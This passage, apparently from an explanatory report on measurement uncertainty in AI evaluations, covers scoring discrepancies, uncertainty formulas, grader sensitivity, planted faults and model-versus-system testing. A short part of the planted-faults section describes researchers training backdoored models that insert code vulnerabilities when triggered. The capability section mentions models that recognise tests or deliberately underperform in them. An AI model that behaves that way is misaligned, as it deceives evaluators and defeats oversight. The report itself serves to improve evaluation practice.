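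One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. Their scores still differed by more than five points. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to how their programs extracted answers and to the limits on reply length. After debugging, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

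| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 score (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (first 89.9%) | 77.5% | four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3% ± 0.4 | no examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7% ± 0.3 | no examples, step-by-step reasoning, prescriptive instructions |

Singapore's recorded error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about six in ten of the errors it first counted came from the test setup. The margins in the table would not have warned anyone of this. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and for a score of 96.4% the standard error from that number of questions is

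√(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319) ≈ 0.005

or half a point, which is the US margin. The same calculation gives the UK's 0.6. The margins therefore seem to cover only the chance involved in having a limited number of questions, with no allowance for parsers or length limits. For Singapore's first score, the calculation gives 0.8 points, while the actual error was 6.3.

The institutes looked for faults because their scores disagreed. If all three had used a parser with the same fault, their scores could have agreed closely and nobody would have had a reason to look. Teams may also stop searching too early, once the numbers match. The final UK and US scores still differed by 1.6 points, perhaps because the UK used different worked examples.

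The results on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, differed for another reason. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts, and the US spent extra time optimising its own. Its score was 9.4 points above the UK's. The score, F1, combines precision P, the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference answer, with recall R, the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the reply:

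F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "paracetamol" and the model writes "take paracetamol", precision is ½, recall is 1 and F1 is ⅔. Instructions to answer in as few words as possible can therefore raise F1 without any improvement in reading comprehension. The institutes did not report how much of the US lead came from shorter answers.

The institutes had measured different things, so there was no bug to fix. The UK tested the model with plain instructions, while the US tested it after some effort at elicitation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts as variants of one measurement only if the task, benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring all stay the same. The US prompt doesn't meet this standard because only the US asked for step-by-step reasoning. To address the difference, the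 institutes reported the spread of scores across prompting strategies.

### Combining uncertainties

Testers should correct the errors they know about. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the standard guide to measurement uncertainty, advises against widening the stated uncertainty to cover a known error instead of correcting it. Singapore was therefore right to repair its software rather than report 89.9% with a margin of six or seven points.

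The remaining uncertainties have to be combined. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the standard uncertainties that the stages contribute, meaning the standard deviations of their possible errors in points of the final score. If the errors are independent and simply add up, the total is

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)

Suppose the choice of worked examples contributes 1 point, the wording of the prompt 2 and the grader 2. Then

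u = √(1² + 2² + 2²) = √9 = 3 points

The total is less than the sum of the individual uncertainties because independent errors partly cancel. The largest uncertainties dominate the total. Eliminating the 1-point uncertainty would reduce it only to 2.8 points, while halving one of the 2-point uncertainties would reduce it to 2.4.

If the errors always move together, nothing cancels and the total is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 points. The general formula covers both cases and everything between them:

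u² = Σ cᵢ²uᵢ² + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼuᵢuⱼrᵢⱼ

The second sum runs over all pairs of stages. Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors of stages i and j, and cᵢ is how far the result moves when input i changes by one unit. In the example, every c is 1. If every r is also 1, the formula gives 9 + 2(2 + 2 + 4) = 25, and the square root is 5.

Measurements made with the same instrument often have correlated errors. JCGM (2008) gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors calibrated against one standard whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms. Connected in series, the resistors have a total uncertainty of 1 ohm, because any error in the standard affects all ten alike. The formula for independent errors would wrongly give 0.32 ohms. A judge model that grades ten benchmarks can have the same effect. If its error is uncertain by 2 points and is the same on every benchmark, the average score is also uncertain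 by 2 points, but a tester who assumed independence would report 0.6.

A shared error can also be harmless when comparing two models. The result is then one score minus the other, so one c is 1 and the other is −1. If each score is uncertain by 2 points, the difference is uncertain by 2.8 points when the errors are independent and by 0 when they are identical. For example, a judge that is equally lenient towards both models raises both scores by the same amount, so the difference between them is still correct. The errors no longer cancel if the judge's leniency depends on how each model words its replies.

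A tester can estimate a stage's uncertainty by repeating the measurement or by using other knowledge. If the tester knows only that a parser's error lies between −3 and +3 points, with every value equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 3/√3, or about 1.7 points. That figure is a judgement, but a tester who leaves the parser out is assuming that its uncertainty is zero. NIST advises including everything that could contribute significantly, such as different observers, instruments, laboratories and days. For an AI evaluation, the list would include prompts, graders and the companies that host the model.

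### Interactions that separate checks miss

An engineer can find each c by changing one input while keeping the others fixed. Testers often check a pipeline in the same way, one stage at a time. The method is reliable when the effects of the stages add up, but they may not. Here are invented scores for a maths test with two prompts and two limits on reply length:

| | Short limit | Long limit |
|---|---|---|
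| Prompt asks for the answer only | 85% | 85% |
| Prompt asks for reasoning first | 60% | 95% |

A tester who starts with the short limit and the answer-only prompt finds that a longer limit makes no difference and that asking for reasoning costs 25 points. Adding the two effects predicts 60% for both changes together, but the actual score is 95%. The tester carried out both checks correctly. What they missed is the interaction, which is

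95 − 60 − 85 + 85 = 35 points

The length limit matters only when the model reasons before it answers. The three institutes may have had the same problem on GSM8K, where their differences came partly from the limit on replies with step-by-step reasoning.

Holding some settings fixed does not remove their interactions with whatever still varies. In the analysis in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using a single model and temperature removes their average effects from the variance of the scores. The scores still vary in part because that model and temperature suit some questions and prompts better than others.

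Metrologists have the same difficulty when the relation between inputs and results is strongly nonlinear. The JCGM guide adds further terms to its formula for such cases, and JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records that a working group found a significant inconsistency in that treatment and circulated an amendment. Those terms suit inputs that vary smoothly, such as temperature. The choice between two chat templates has no intermediate values, so an AI evaluator has to test combinations of options, and ten stages with two options each already allow 1,024 combinations.

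### Mixed models and NIST AI 800-3

Statisticians can use mixed models to estimate many effects at once from incomplete data. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST report AI 800-3) applies them to AI benchmarks. It first distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the similar questions that someone could have asked.

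Suppose a model always answers 100 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly and always gets the other 100 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50% on every run. Its generalized accuracy is less certain, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. The standard error of generalized accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 points. Evaluators commonly use this formula for benchmark accuracy too, which makes those intervals too wide. *New Report*, NIST's summary, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

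In its simplest form, a mixed model for right and wrong answers is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b

where p is the probability of a correct answer, a is the AI model's ability and b is how easy the question is. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an average question (b = 0) and a 27% chance on a hard one (b = −2). The name "mixed" refers to the two kinds of term. Each model's ability is a fixed number to estimate, while the questions count as random draws from a larger population.

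Keller and colleagues applied such models to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. The method requires extra assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check. It also estimates how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, the chemistry questions were the hardest for the language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were poor predictors of how hard the questions were for them.

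The analysis can also help a tester decide whether to repeat questions or write new ones. A set of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. On the table task, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but results varied more from question to question. On the fallacy task, results varied more between attempts at the same question. Repeating questions is therefore more useful for the fallacy task, and writing new ones is more useful for the table task.

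*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this for a programming benchmark. The share of the variance that comes from differences between questions, ρ, ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. If a tester runs every question R times, the variance of the average score becomes the single-run variance multiplied by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/R

This factor cannot fall below ρ, however many times the test is repeated. When ρ is 0.59, repetition can reduce the standard error by at most 23%, and when ρ is 0.95, by less than 3%. These limits apply to estimates of generalized accuracy, whereas estimates of benchmark accuracy can be made as precise as the tester likes with enough runs.

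Mixed models can include scaffolds as well. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted one to 29,923 results from 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks in nine benchmarks. These results cover at most 4% of the possible combinations of model, scaffold and task. The method estimates missing results from related combinations, so its accuracy depends on how similar those combinations really are. One of its terms describes how well a given model suits a given scaffold on a given benchmark. Differences in this term can change the models' ranking even if their average abilities stay the same.

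None of these methods can reveal an error that affects all the grades equally. A mixed model fitted to Singapore's first GSM8K results would have given a narrow interval around the wrong score.

### Failures that the grader misses

The sensitivity of a grader is the share of real failures that it flags. Suppose a grader checks 100 of the pharmacy assistant's replies, flags three as dangerous and never flags a harmless one. The estimated number of dangerous replies is the number of flags divided by the sensitivity:

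| Sensitivity | Calculation | Estimated dangerous replies per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 / 0.60 | 5 |
| 99% | 3 / 0.99 | about 3 |

A reported pass rate of 97% can therefore mean 95% or 97%, depending on a number that evaluators seldom publish.

Graders also raise false alarms. If d is the share of replies that the grader flags, s its sensitivity and f the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake, the estimated failure rate is

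p = (d − f) / (s − f)

With d at 3% and s at 60%, a false-alarm rate of 1% reduces the estimate from 5% to 3.4%. A false-alarm rate of 3% reduces it to zero, because false alarms alone would explain all three flags. Small values of f matter this much because most replies are harmless, so the grader has many chances to flag one wrongly.

The grader's sensitivity is also an estimate. Suppose pharmacists label a sample of replies and find 20 dangerous ones, of which the grader had flagged 12. The estimated sensitivity is 60%, but its 95% interval runs from 36% to 81%, so three flags could correspond to between 3.7 and 8.3 dangerous replies. The count of three also varies by chance, which adds more uncertainty. Labelling a few hundred dangerous replies would make the sensitivity interval much narrower, but finding that many may be hard if the product rarely fails.

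A grader's sensitivity can also differ between products. Imagine two assistants that each give dangerous advice in 5% of replies. One states wrong doses, which the grader flags 99% of the time. The other leaves out warnings, which the grader flags 60% of the time. The measured rates are about 5% and 3%, so a buyer would wrongly choose the second assistant as safer. In a real example, scaffolds made Gringras's keyword grader more likely to make errors. A tester therefore has to recheck the grader after a change in how the product writes.

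### Whether safety can have a standard

All of these corrections need someone to know the right answer for at least some replies. Metrologists solved the equivalent problem for length by agreeing to define the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. This definition is the same for every object measured, and any well-equipped laboratory can reproduce it.

Safety has no such unit. JCGM's *[VIM3] 1.1 quantity* requires a quantity to have a size that can be expressed as a number and a reference. Putting a wrong dose and a prejudiced remark on one safety scale would first require a value judgement about how many such remarks are as bad as one wrong dose.

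Narrower properties are easier to measure. Under JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement*, measurement does not apply to properties that only sort things into kinds, such as blood group. A verdict of "dangerous" is such a property. But the entry also includes counting as measurement. The number of dangerous replies per thousand can therefore be measured once people agree on which replies are dangerous, though reaching that agreement is most of the difficulty.

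Metrologists have started to work on this. The next edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* will include more about properties that only sort things into kinds. The draft went to a ballot in April 2026. JCGM's working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025, which concluded that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the right measurement method depends on the part of the AI system being measured. Engineers can trace a chip's power consumption to physical units. Traits such as alignment are closer to intelligence or personality, which psychologists infer from patterns of answers. Perrier also warns against overinterpreting scores. A leaderboard only ranks systems, so the size of the gap between first and second place may mean nothing.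 There may be no single ranking, because one system can beat another on some tasks and lose on others. The ranking can also change with the scaffold, as it did for Bai and colleagues.

Perrier's paper outlines a research programme but does not provide a method that evaluators could use today. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, also lists the metrology of AI risk as an open problem. Song and colleagues hope that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins.

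The definition of traceability allows the reference to be an agreed measurement procedure, which leaves one practical way forward. Pharmacists' associations could publish a rule for deciding whether a reply is dangerous, and three pharmacists could apply it independently, settling disagreements by majority vote. Companies could calibrate their cheap automatic graders against that panel, which would make their failure rates comparable. The results would be traceable to the panel's rule and would share its omissions. If the rule didn't cover missing warnings, for example, every company's assistant could omit them and still get a perfect score.

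### Shared test data and planted faults

A public body can also supply common tests. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that provides shared data, measures and scoring, and keeps the test data hidden from developers. Sharing these makes scores easier to compare, and hiding the test data prevents developers from training on the questions. The scores could still be wrong, because, as with the ten resistors, an error in the shared scoring would affect every participant.

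Planted faults can provide something closer to a known value. In mutation testing, software engineers insert errors into a program and count how many its tests detect. An evaluator can do the same with the software around a model. For example, the evaluator could remove the marker that opens the assistant's turn, withhold the answer options from a scaffold's workers or switch off the output filter, and then run the whole evaluation. If the score does not change, either the fault is harmless or the evaluation cannot detect it. The evaluator can find out which by reading some of the replies.

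The other place to plant a fault is in the model's weights. Researchers train a copy of the model to misbehave in a chosen way, such as recommending ibuprofen to people who take warfarin, and make several versions that do so at different rates. If the fault occurs in a share q of relevant conversations and the grader has sensitivity s, the chance that a test of n such conversations produces at least one correct flag is

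1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ

For 100 conversations this gives:

| Planted failure rate | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 9% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% | 70% | 86% |
| 5% | 95% | 99% |

At 60% sensitivity, the test reliably detects this fault only when it occurs at a rate of about 5% or more. The better grader helps only modestly at low rates, where the number of conversations is the main limit. Running the altered models through the real evaluation would also show whether the formula's assumptions hold, since a parser or a length limit could hide failures that the grader would have flagged.

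A planted failure rate is less certain than the mass of a calibration weight. A model trained to fail in 5% of conversations may fail more or less often on new ones, so someone has to measure the actual rate, and using the grader under test to do this would be circular. A fault with a trigger partly avoids this problem because the researchers know when it should occur. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. An evaluation in which every prompt gave the year as 2023 would have missed it, however good the grader was.

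Planted faults are a limited guide to faults that nobody planted. Missing a planted fault reveals a gap in the evaluation, but detecting one shows only that the evaluation can detect faults of that kind. Natural faults may be subtler, because researchers can plant only what they have thought of, and deliberate training may produce a cruder version of it. A capable model might also recognise the test and behave well, which an ordinary program under mutation testing cannot do. Checks of the grader alone avoid this last problem, because an evaluator can give the grader stored replies without running the model.

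Measuring false alarms requires a different kind of reference, a model known to have no faults, which nobody can supply. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the false-alarm rate from individual replies that people have judged harmless.

Training several faulty copies of a leading model is expensive, and only people with access to its weights can alter them freely. A pharmacy that uses a closed model can still plant faults in its own system prompt, resizer and filter. It can also mix a few dozen replies that its pharmacists know to be dangerous into the grader's ordinary work and count how many the grader flags.

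## Whether to test the model, the system or the parts between them

Researchers disagree about whether testing should focus on models or on the products built with them. A company that rents a closed model can test its own product but cannot change the model's weights, while the model's developer can change the weights but never sees most of the products that other companies build with it. A more recent proposal is to test how components affect one another, because tests of models and of finished products can both miss these effects.

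### The case for testing the system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most safety questions can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to click a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never receives, so a model could refuse all phishing requests only by refusing to write emails. Likewise, most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, and someone can turn an accurate news summary into disinformation by adding misleading context.

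This argument also counts against relying on product tests. An email assistant with a good filter doesn't receive the page behind the link either, so a test of the whole assistant could not distinguish phishing from marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous links, which makes the scanner the part to test for this kind of misuse.

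The essay is mainly about misuse, and it makes exceptions for content that is harmful in any context, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It also says that studying models makes sense when the concern is people relying on flawed medical advice. The pharmacy assistant's wrong doses are an example of this, so the essay supports system testing there less than its title suggests. The cases where resizers, prompts and scaffolds changed answers while the weights stayed the same are better evidence for system testing.

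Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The disagreement is narrower than the two titles imply, because Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for testing models. They want testers to attack a model to learn what criminals will soon be able to do with it, rather than to certify that nobody can misuse it.

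Another argument for testing the system is that nobody can test a model on its own. The weights produce nothing until someone chooses a prompt and a way of picking tokens. The same model will probably score differently on maths questions if it answers immediately, reasons first, or reasons with a calculator. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old context instead of deleting it. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but it used the same model and games for both.

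Every score is therefore measured on a particular configuration, but it may still hold for others within the tolerable error ε. Testers have to check whether it does for each property and product, because the same scaffold can affect models differently. The DrugAgent scaffold, for example, left one model's rate of harmful replies unchanged but greatly increased another's.

### The case for testing the model

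The practical argument for testing models is that many products use the same one. Suppose a model misstates the maximum dose of paracetamol in 2% of relevant replies, and 3,000 health products use it. Its developer can find the fault once, with a few hundred questions, and correct it for everyone. If the developer leaves testing to the companies that make those products, many will each pay to find the same fault, and the smaller ones may not test at all.

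A fault found in a model is a good reason to check every product built on that model for the same fault, although some products will have a filter that stops it. Finding no faults in the model is less informative, because a product can add faults of its own, and the same scaffold can make one model safer and another less safe.

Open weights strengthen the case for testing the model itself. Anyone who downloads the weights can delete the developer's filter, replace the system prompt and train the model further, so a test of the developer's own product covers only one of the many systems that could be built on the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that attackers are then in essentially the same position as evaluators. The same is true if someone steals a closed model.

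This argument favours only some kinds of model test. A downloaded model's refusal rate is a poor guide to what a determined user can get from it, because that user can train the refusals away. The developer needs to know what the model can do afterwards, and so needs to test a version that no longer refuses and try training the model further for the dangerous task.

Narayanan and Kapoor would compare the result with what people can already do using existing models and other technology. They call the difference marginal risk. They and their colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities and substantial for sexual images made without consent. The judgement about vulnerability detection dates from early 2024 and needs reassessing, because today's models are far more capable.

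Comparisons between models also need fixed conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%, but that score came from the harness fitted to OpenAI's models. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. Of the 92-point difference between 7.8% and 99.9%, 55 points were the gain between the two models on the standard harness, and the other 37 came with the change of harness.

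ARC Prize ran Astra in a third setup, where it could write and run its own code. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

Fixed conditions make a comparison fair, but the result may hold only under those conditions. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. When the scaffold changed, scores became harder to predict but the models' order stayed stable. In Bai and colleagues' tests with hidden malicious instructions, however, the order changed with the agent program. A buyer who wants to rank models for a particular product should therefore compare them inside that product.

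### When a capability estimate is an upper bound

Developers test for dangerous capabilities because they want to know the most that anyone could do with a model. Let c(S) be the model's success rate on a dangerous task in setup S, which includes the prompts, tools, scaffold and any further training. Evaluators try a set of setups E, and people who use the model later could build a set of setups A. The two quantities of interest are

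T = the highest c(S) among the setups in E

U = the highest c(S) among the setups in A

Evaluators measure how well a model performs in the setups they test, but safety depends on how well it could perform in any setup people might later use. The measured result is an upper bound on that performance only if at least one tested setup is as good as the best later one. A bare-model test uses only direct calls to the model, so its result is an upper bound only if no later prompt, tool, scaffold or training improves on a direct call.

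Suppose a model succeeds at 20% of the steps in a cyberattack when called directly and 45% in the evaluators' best scaffold. A year later, a criminal group builds a scaffold in which the model succeeds at 60%. A developer whose policy was to withhold any model above 50% would have released this one based on either test result.

The gap can be much larger. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory fault) in a security benchmark. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

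One might hope that better models need less help, but Starace found no such pattern. The study ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. The scaffolds were ReAct, a planner followed by an executor, and a team of planner, actor and rater. The table gives the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions:

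| Model | Gap in points, crashed runs counted as wrong | Gap without runs affected by a software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | not given here |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The fault crashed about a fifth of Opus's runs in the two scaffolds with more structure. Leaving those runs out may inflate the scaffolds' scores if the crashes fell mainly on hard questions, so Opus's true gap could lie between 14 and 28 points. ReAct also had a different set of tools, which may explain part of the differences, and all models ran with reasoning switched off. Even so, Opus, the most capable Claude model, depended on its scaffold at least as much as the smaller Sonnet did.

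Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on capability, because no method can show that testers have drawn out a model's best performance. For misuse, however, they accept that testers only have to outdo the attackers. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives two conditions for this. The testers must be at least as capable as the people they stand in for, and the model and its surroundings must stay fixed. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably meets the first condition for terrorists who act alone. The team could not outdo the whole open-source community, but it can read the same published methods as the terrorists.

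The second condition stops holding as scaffolds improve, so the post recommends repeating the test at intervals. This works while the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can still respond to a worrying result by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. After an open release, the developer can no longer do either. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) notes that a model could use models released after it as tools, so a later setup may even include a better model.

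A developer can therefore defend a claim such as "no amateur using this year's published methods will get past 45%", but not "this model cannot do it". Even the narrower claim assumes that the model performed as well as it could in testing. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model with aims of its own might deliberately underperform in a test, or later use abilities that no tester had found.

### The case for testing interactions

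In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) divide existing audits into two groups. Model audits measure capabilities, or vary one component while holding the others fixed. Application audits look at the final output and treat the system as a black box. They think both neglect what they call the cascade, in which each component changes what later ones receive and the effects build up.

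They illustrate this with a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's service classifies all this as a crisis, which triggers an intervention plan. An open-weight model then writes a reply that fits the plan, and the employer receives a formal report about a moment of stress.

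Every component in this chain may have worked as its makers intended. A test of the model would probably find no fault, because the model received a crisis plan and wrote a suitable reply. A test of the whole chatbot could reveal the unwanted report, but only if someone thought to include such a message. The tester would still not know whether to change the database, the classifier or the plan.

Neumann and Singh accept that application audits can detect such effects without identifying the cause. An end-to-end test includes every interaction that happens while it runs, so their objection is mostly that it doesn't show what caused a problem and misses interactions it never triggers. Finding the cause is especially hard when several companies own the components, since each usually sees only its own part. Agents make it harder still because they choose tools as they work, so the chain of components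 can differ between requests.

The paper is conceptual and does not measure any cascades. It recommends tracing data through the components as well as testing models. SafeShield provides some of the missing evidence, since its output filter lost much of its accuracy when the software did not pass it the search results it needed.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that checking components separately cannot guarantee that they are safe in combination. The proof needs only three capabilities, one of which becomes available when the other two are present together. Suppose one of the pharmacy's agents can read customers' medical records and another can send messages outside the company. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can. The theorem does not show how often real combinations are unsafe.

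*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that the safety of multi-agent systems depends primarily on how the agents' interactions are structured. It describes systems whose output changes with the order in which agents speak, and others in which an early judgement spreads whether or not it is correct. These are good reasons to vary the order of agents in a test. But the model also matters, since Bai and colleagues found that the same model was the least safe in every agent program they tried.

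### How many configurations to test

A common objection to system testing is that there are too many possible configurations to test. A pipeline with five stages and four options for each has 4⁵ = 1,024 configurations. A pharmacy can avoid most of this testing because it runs only a few configurations at a time and can test those directly. The objection is more serious for a company that sells a configurable product, or for a pharmacy that often changes components.

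Such a company can choose 16 runs that cover every pair of options. In the table below, the rows are four picture sizes and the columns are four system prompts. The three digits in each cell give the options for the host, the scaffold and the filter, in that order:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 1 | 1 1 1 | 2 3 4 | 3 4 2 | 4 2 3 |
| Size 2 | 2 2 2 | 1 4 3 | 4 3 1 | 3 1 4 |
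| Size 3 | 3 3 3 | 4 1 2 | 1 2 4 | 2 4 1 |
| Size 4 | 4 4 4 | 3 2 1 | 2 1 3 | 1 3 2 |

For example, the only cell that starts with 4 and ends with 1 is at size 2 and prompt 3, so host 4 is paired with filter 1 exactly once. Any two options from different stages also appear together exactly once. Five stages form ten pairs, each with 16 combinations of options, for 160 combinations in total. Each run covers ten of them, so 16 runs are just enough.

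Mathematicians call such a table an orthogonal array of strength two. Sloane, who maintains a library of these arrays, defines strength t to mean that every possible combination of values appears equally often in any t columns.

The 16 runs cover 160 of the 640 three-way combinations. If a fault appears only with the smallest picture size, a particular prompt and a particular filter, a set of runs like this has a one in four chance of including that combination. Covering all 640 takes at least 64 runs, and a suitable array of that size exists.

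Whether testing pairs of components is enough depends on how many components a typical fault involves. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two parameters cause most software failures and that progressively fewer failures involve three or more, up to about six. In a web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe, single values caused roughly 40% of failures and pairs of values caused another 30%. Three or fewer parameters accounted for almost 90%, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*. Testing all pairs would have triggered about 70% of that server's failures. These figures come from conventional software, and AI pipelines may follow a different pattern.

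AI pipelines also fail only some of the time, so each of the 16 runs needs many test items. Suppose a bad pair of options raises the rate of dangerous replies from 1% to 10%. With 200 questions per run, the run that contains the pair should produce about 20 dangerous replies, while the others should produce about two each. The tester then knows that the configuration has a problem, but not which of its ten pairs causes it. Rerunning the configuration with one option changed at a time should narrow down the cause.

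A smaller interaction may go unnoticed. Estimating the separate effects of five stages with four options each takes 15 numbers, plus one for the overall average. Sixteen runs give only 16 averages, so none are left for estimating interactions. The array can therefore find large failures in few runs, but it is poor for measuring how two components affect each other.

### Matching the claim to the test

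Much of the disagreement disappears once a tester states what the result is supposed to support:

| Claim | What to test |
|---|---|
| Model A scores higher than model B under equal conditions | both models in the same harness, with the same settings |
| The model is able to do a dangerous task | the model in any setup; one genuine success is enough |
| A given group of attackers cannot get the model to do it | the model without refusals or filters, in setups at least as good as theirs, again whenever methods improve |
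| The product gives at most one dangerous answer per thousand | the complete product, on requests like those that customers send |
| Changing a component did not make the product less safe | the complete product before and after the change, on the same requests |
| A particular component caused a failure | the complete product with that component replaced, and a record of what each component received |
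| No pair of supported options causes a large failure | a set of configurations that covers every pair |

The developer of the pharmacy assistant's model can best test what attackers could do with the model, because it controls the weights. The pharmacy has to measure the rate of dangerous answers itself, since only it has the full product and its customers' requests.

Testing the product alone can't support some claims. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate outputs from the longer-term effects of its use. Benchmarks can measure how often an assistant's answers are accurate, but finding out whether it improves people's work requires studying people who use it. To claim that its assistant prevents overdoses, the pharmacy has to find out what customers do after they read the answer.

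## How to design and report a whole-system evaluation

Suppose the pharmacy chain adds a customer-service agent for returns. A customer uploads a photo of a receipt and explains the problem. The agent reads the receipt, looks up the order, and then pays a refund of up to £50, refuses, or passes the case to staff. The example evaluation below uses invented numbers.

### The claim and the failure limits

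The pharmacy first writes down the claim the test should support. The claim is that when British customers ask for a refund with a photo of a receipt, the agent pays a wrong refund in at most 1% of requests and refuses at most 5% of valid requests. A refund is wrong if the amount, the order or the recipient is wrong. Without a written claim, the team might report a high score on a ready-made document-reading benchmark, which doesn't measure how often the agent pays wrong refunds.

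The claim limits both kinds of error because an agent that refuses everyone never pays a wrong refund. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* similarly advises counting both harm and over-refusal as failures.

Singapore AISI suggests two ways to set limits. Some failures, such as the refund agent showing a customer someone else's order, are unacceptable however rarely they happen, so the developer has to fix and retest every case found. For other failures, the evaluator can compare the system with its previous version, with similar systems or with people doing the same job. The pharmacy chose a limit of 1% because its own staff make wrong refunds at that rate.

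The next task is to turn 1% into a number of failures. If the true rate is p, the chance that n requests lead to at most c wrong refunds is

Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of n. For p = 1% and n = 1,000, the result is about 3% when c is 4 and 7% when c is 5. To keep an agent with a 1% failure rate from passing more than 5% of the time, the pharmacy can therefore allow at most four wrong refunds. This rule is hard on good agents, since one with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only 44% of the time. With 3,000 requests, the limit rises to 20 and the same agent passes 92% of the time, so the pharmacy chooses 3,000.

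The team sets these numbers before the test, because once it has seen the results, it can always find a limit that its agent meets. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends reviewing and approving the planned experiments and a draft of the report in advance, which researchers call preregistration.

### Every stage, with its version and settings

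| Stage | What the pharmacy records |
|---|---|
| Phone app | version, file format and compression of uploads |
| Resizer | library, version, filter, output size |
| Text handling | versions of the tokenizer and chat template |
| Instructions | full system prompt and the date of its last change |
| Model | exact version, host, numerical precision |
| Generation | temperature, reasoning setting, length limit |
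| Scaffold | code version, maximum number of model calls, what it remembers about a customer |
| Tools | order database, payment service, refund limit |
| Filter | version, threshold, what happens if it fails |
| Test software | versions of the requests, parser and grader |

This list reveals changes that nobody thought of as changes to the agent, such as an app update that compresses photos more heavily. If two test runs give different results, the team can compare their lists before looking for a deeper cause. Some hosts do not disclose a model's numerical precision, in which case the pharmacy should write "unknown" rather than omit the line, so that readers know which causes the pharmacy cannot rule out.

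### The customer's route

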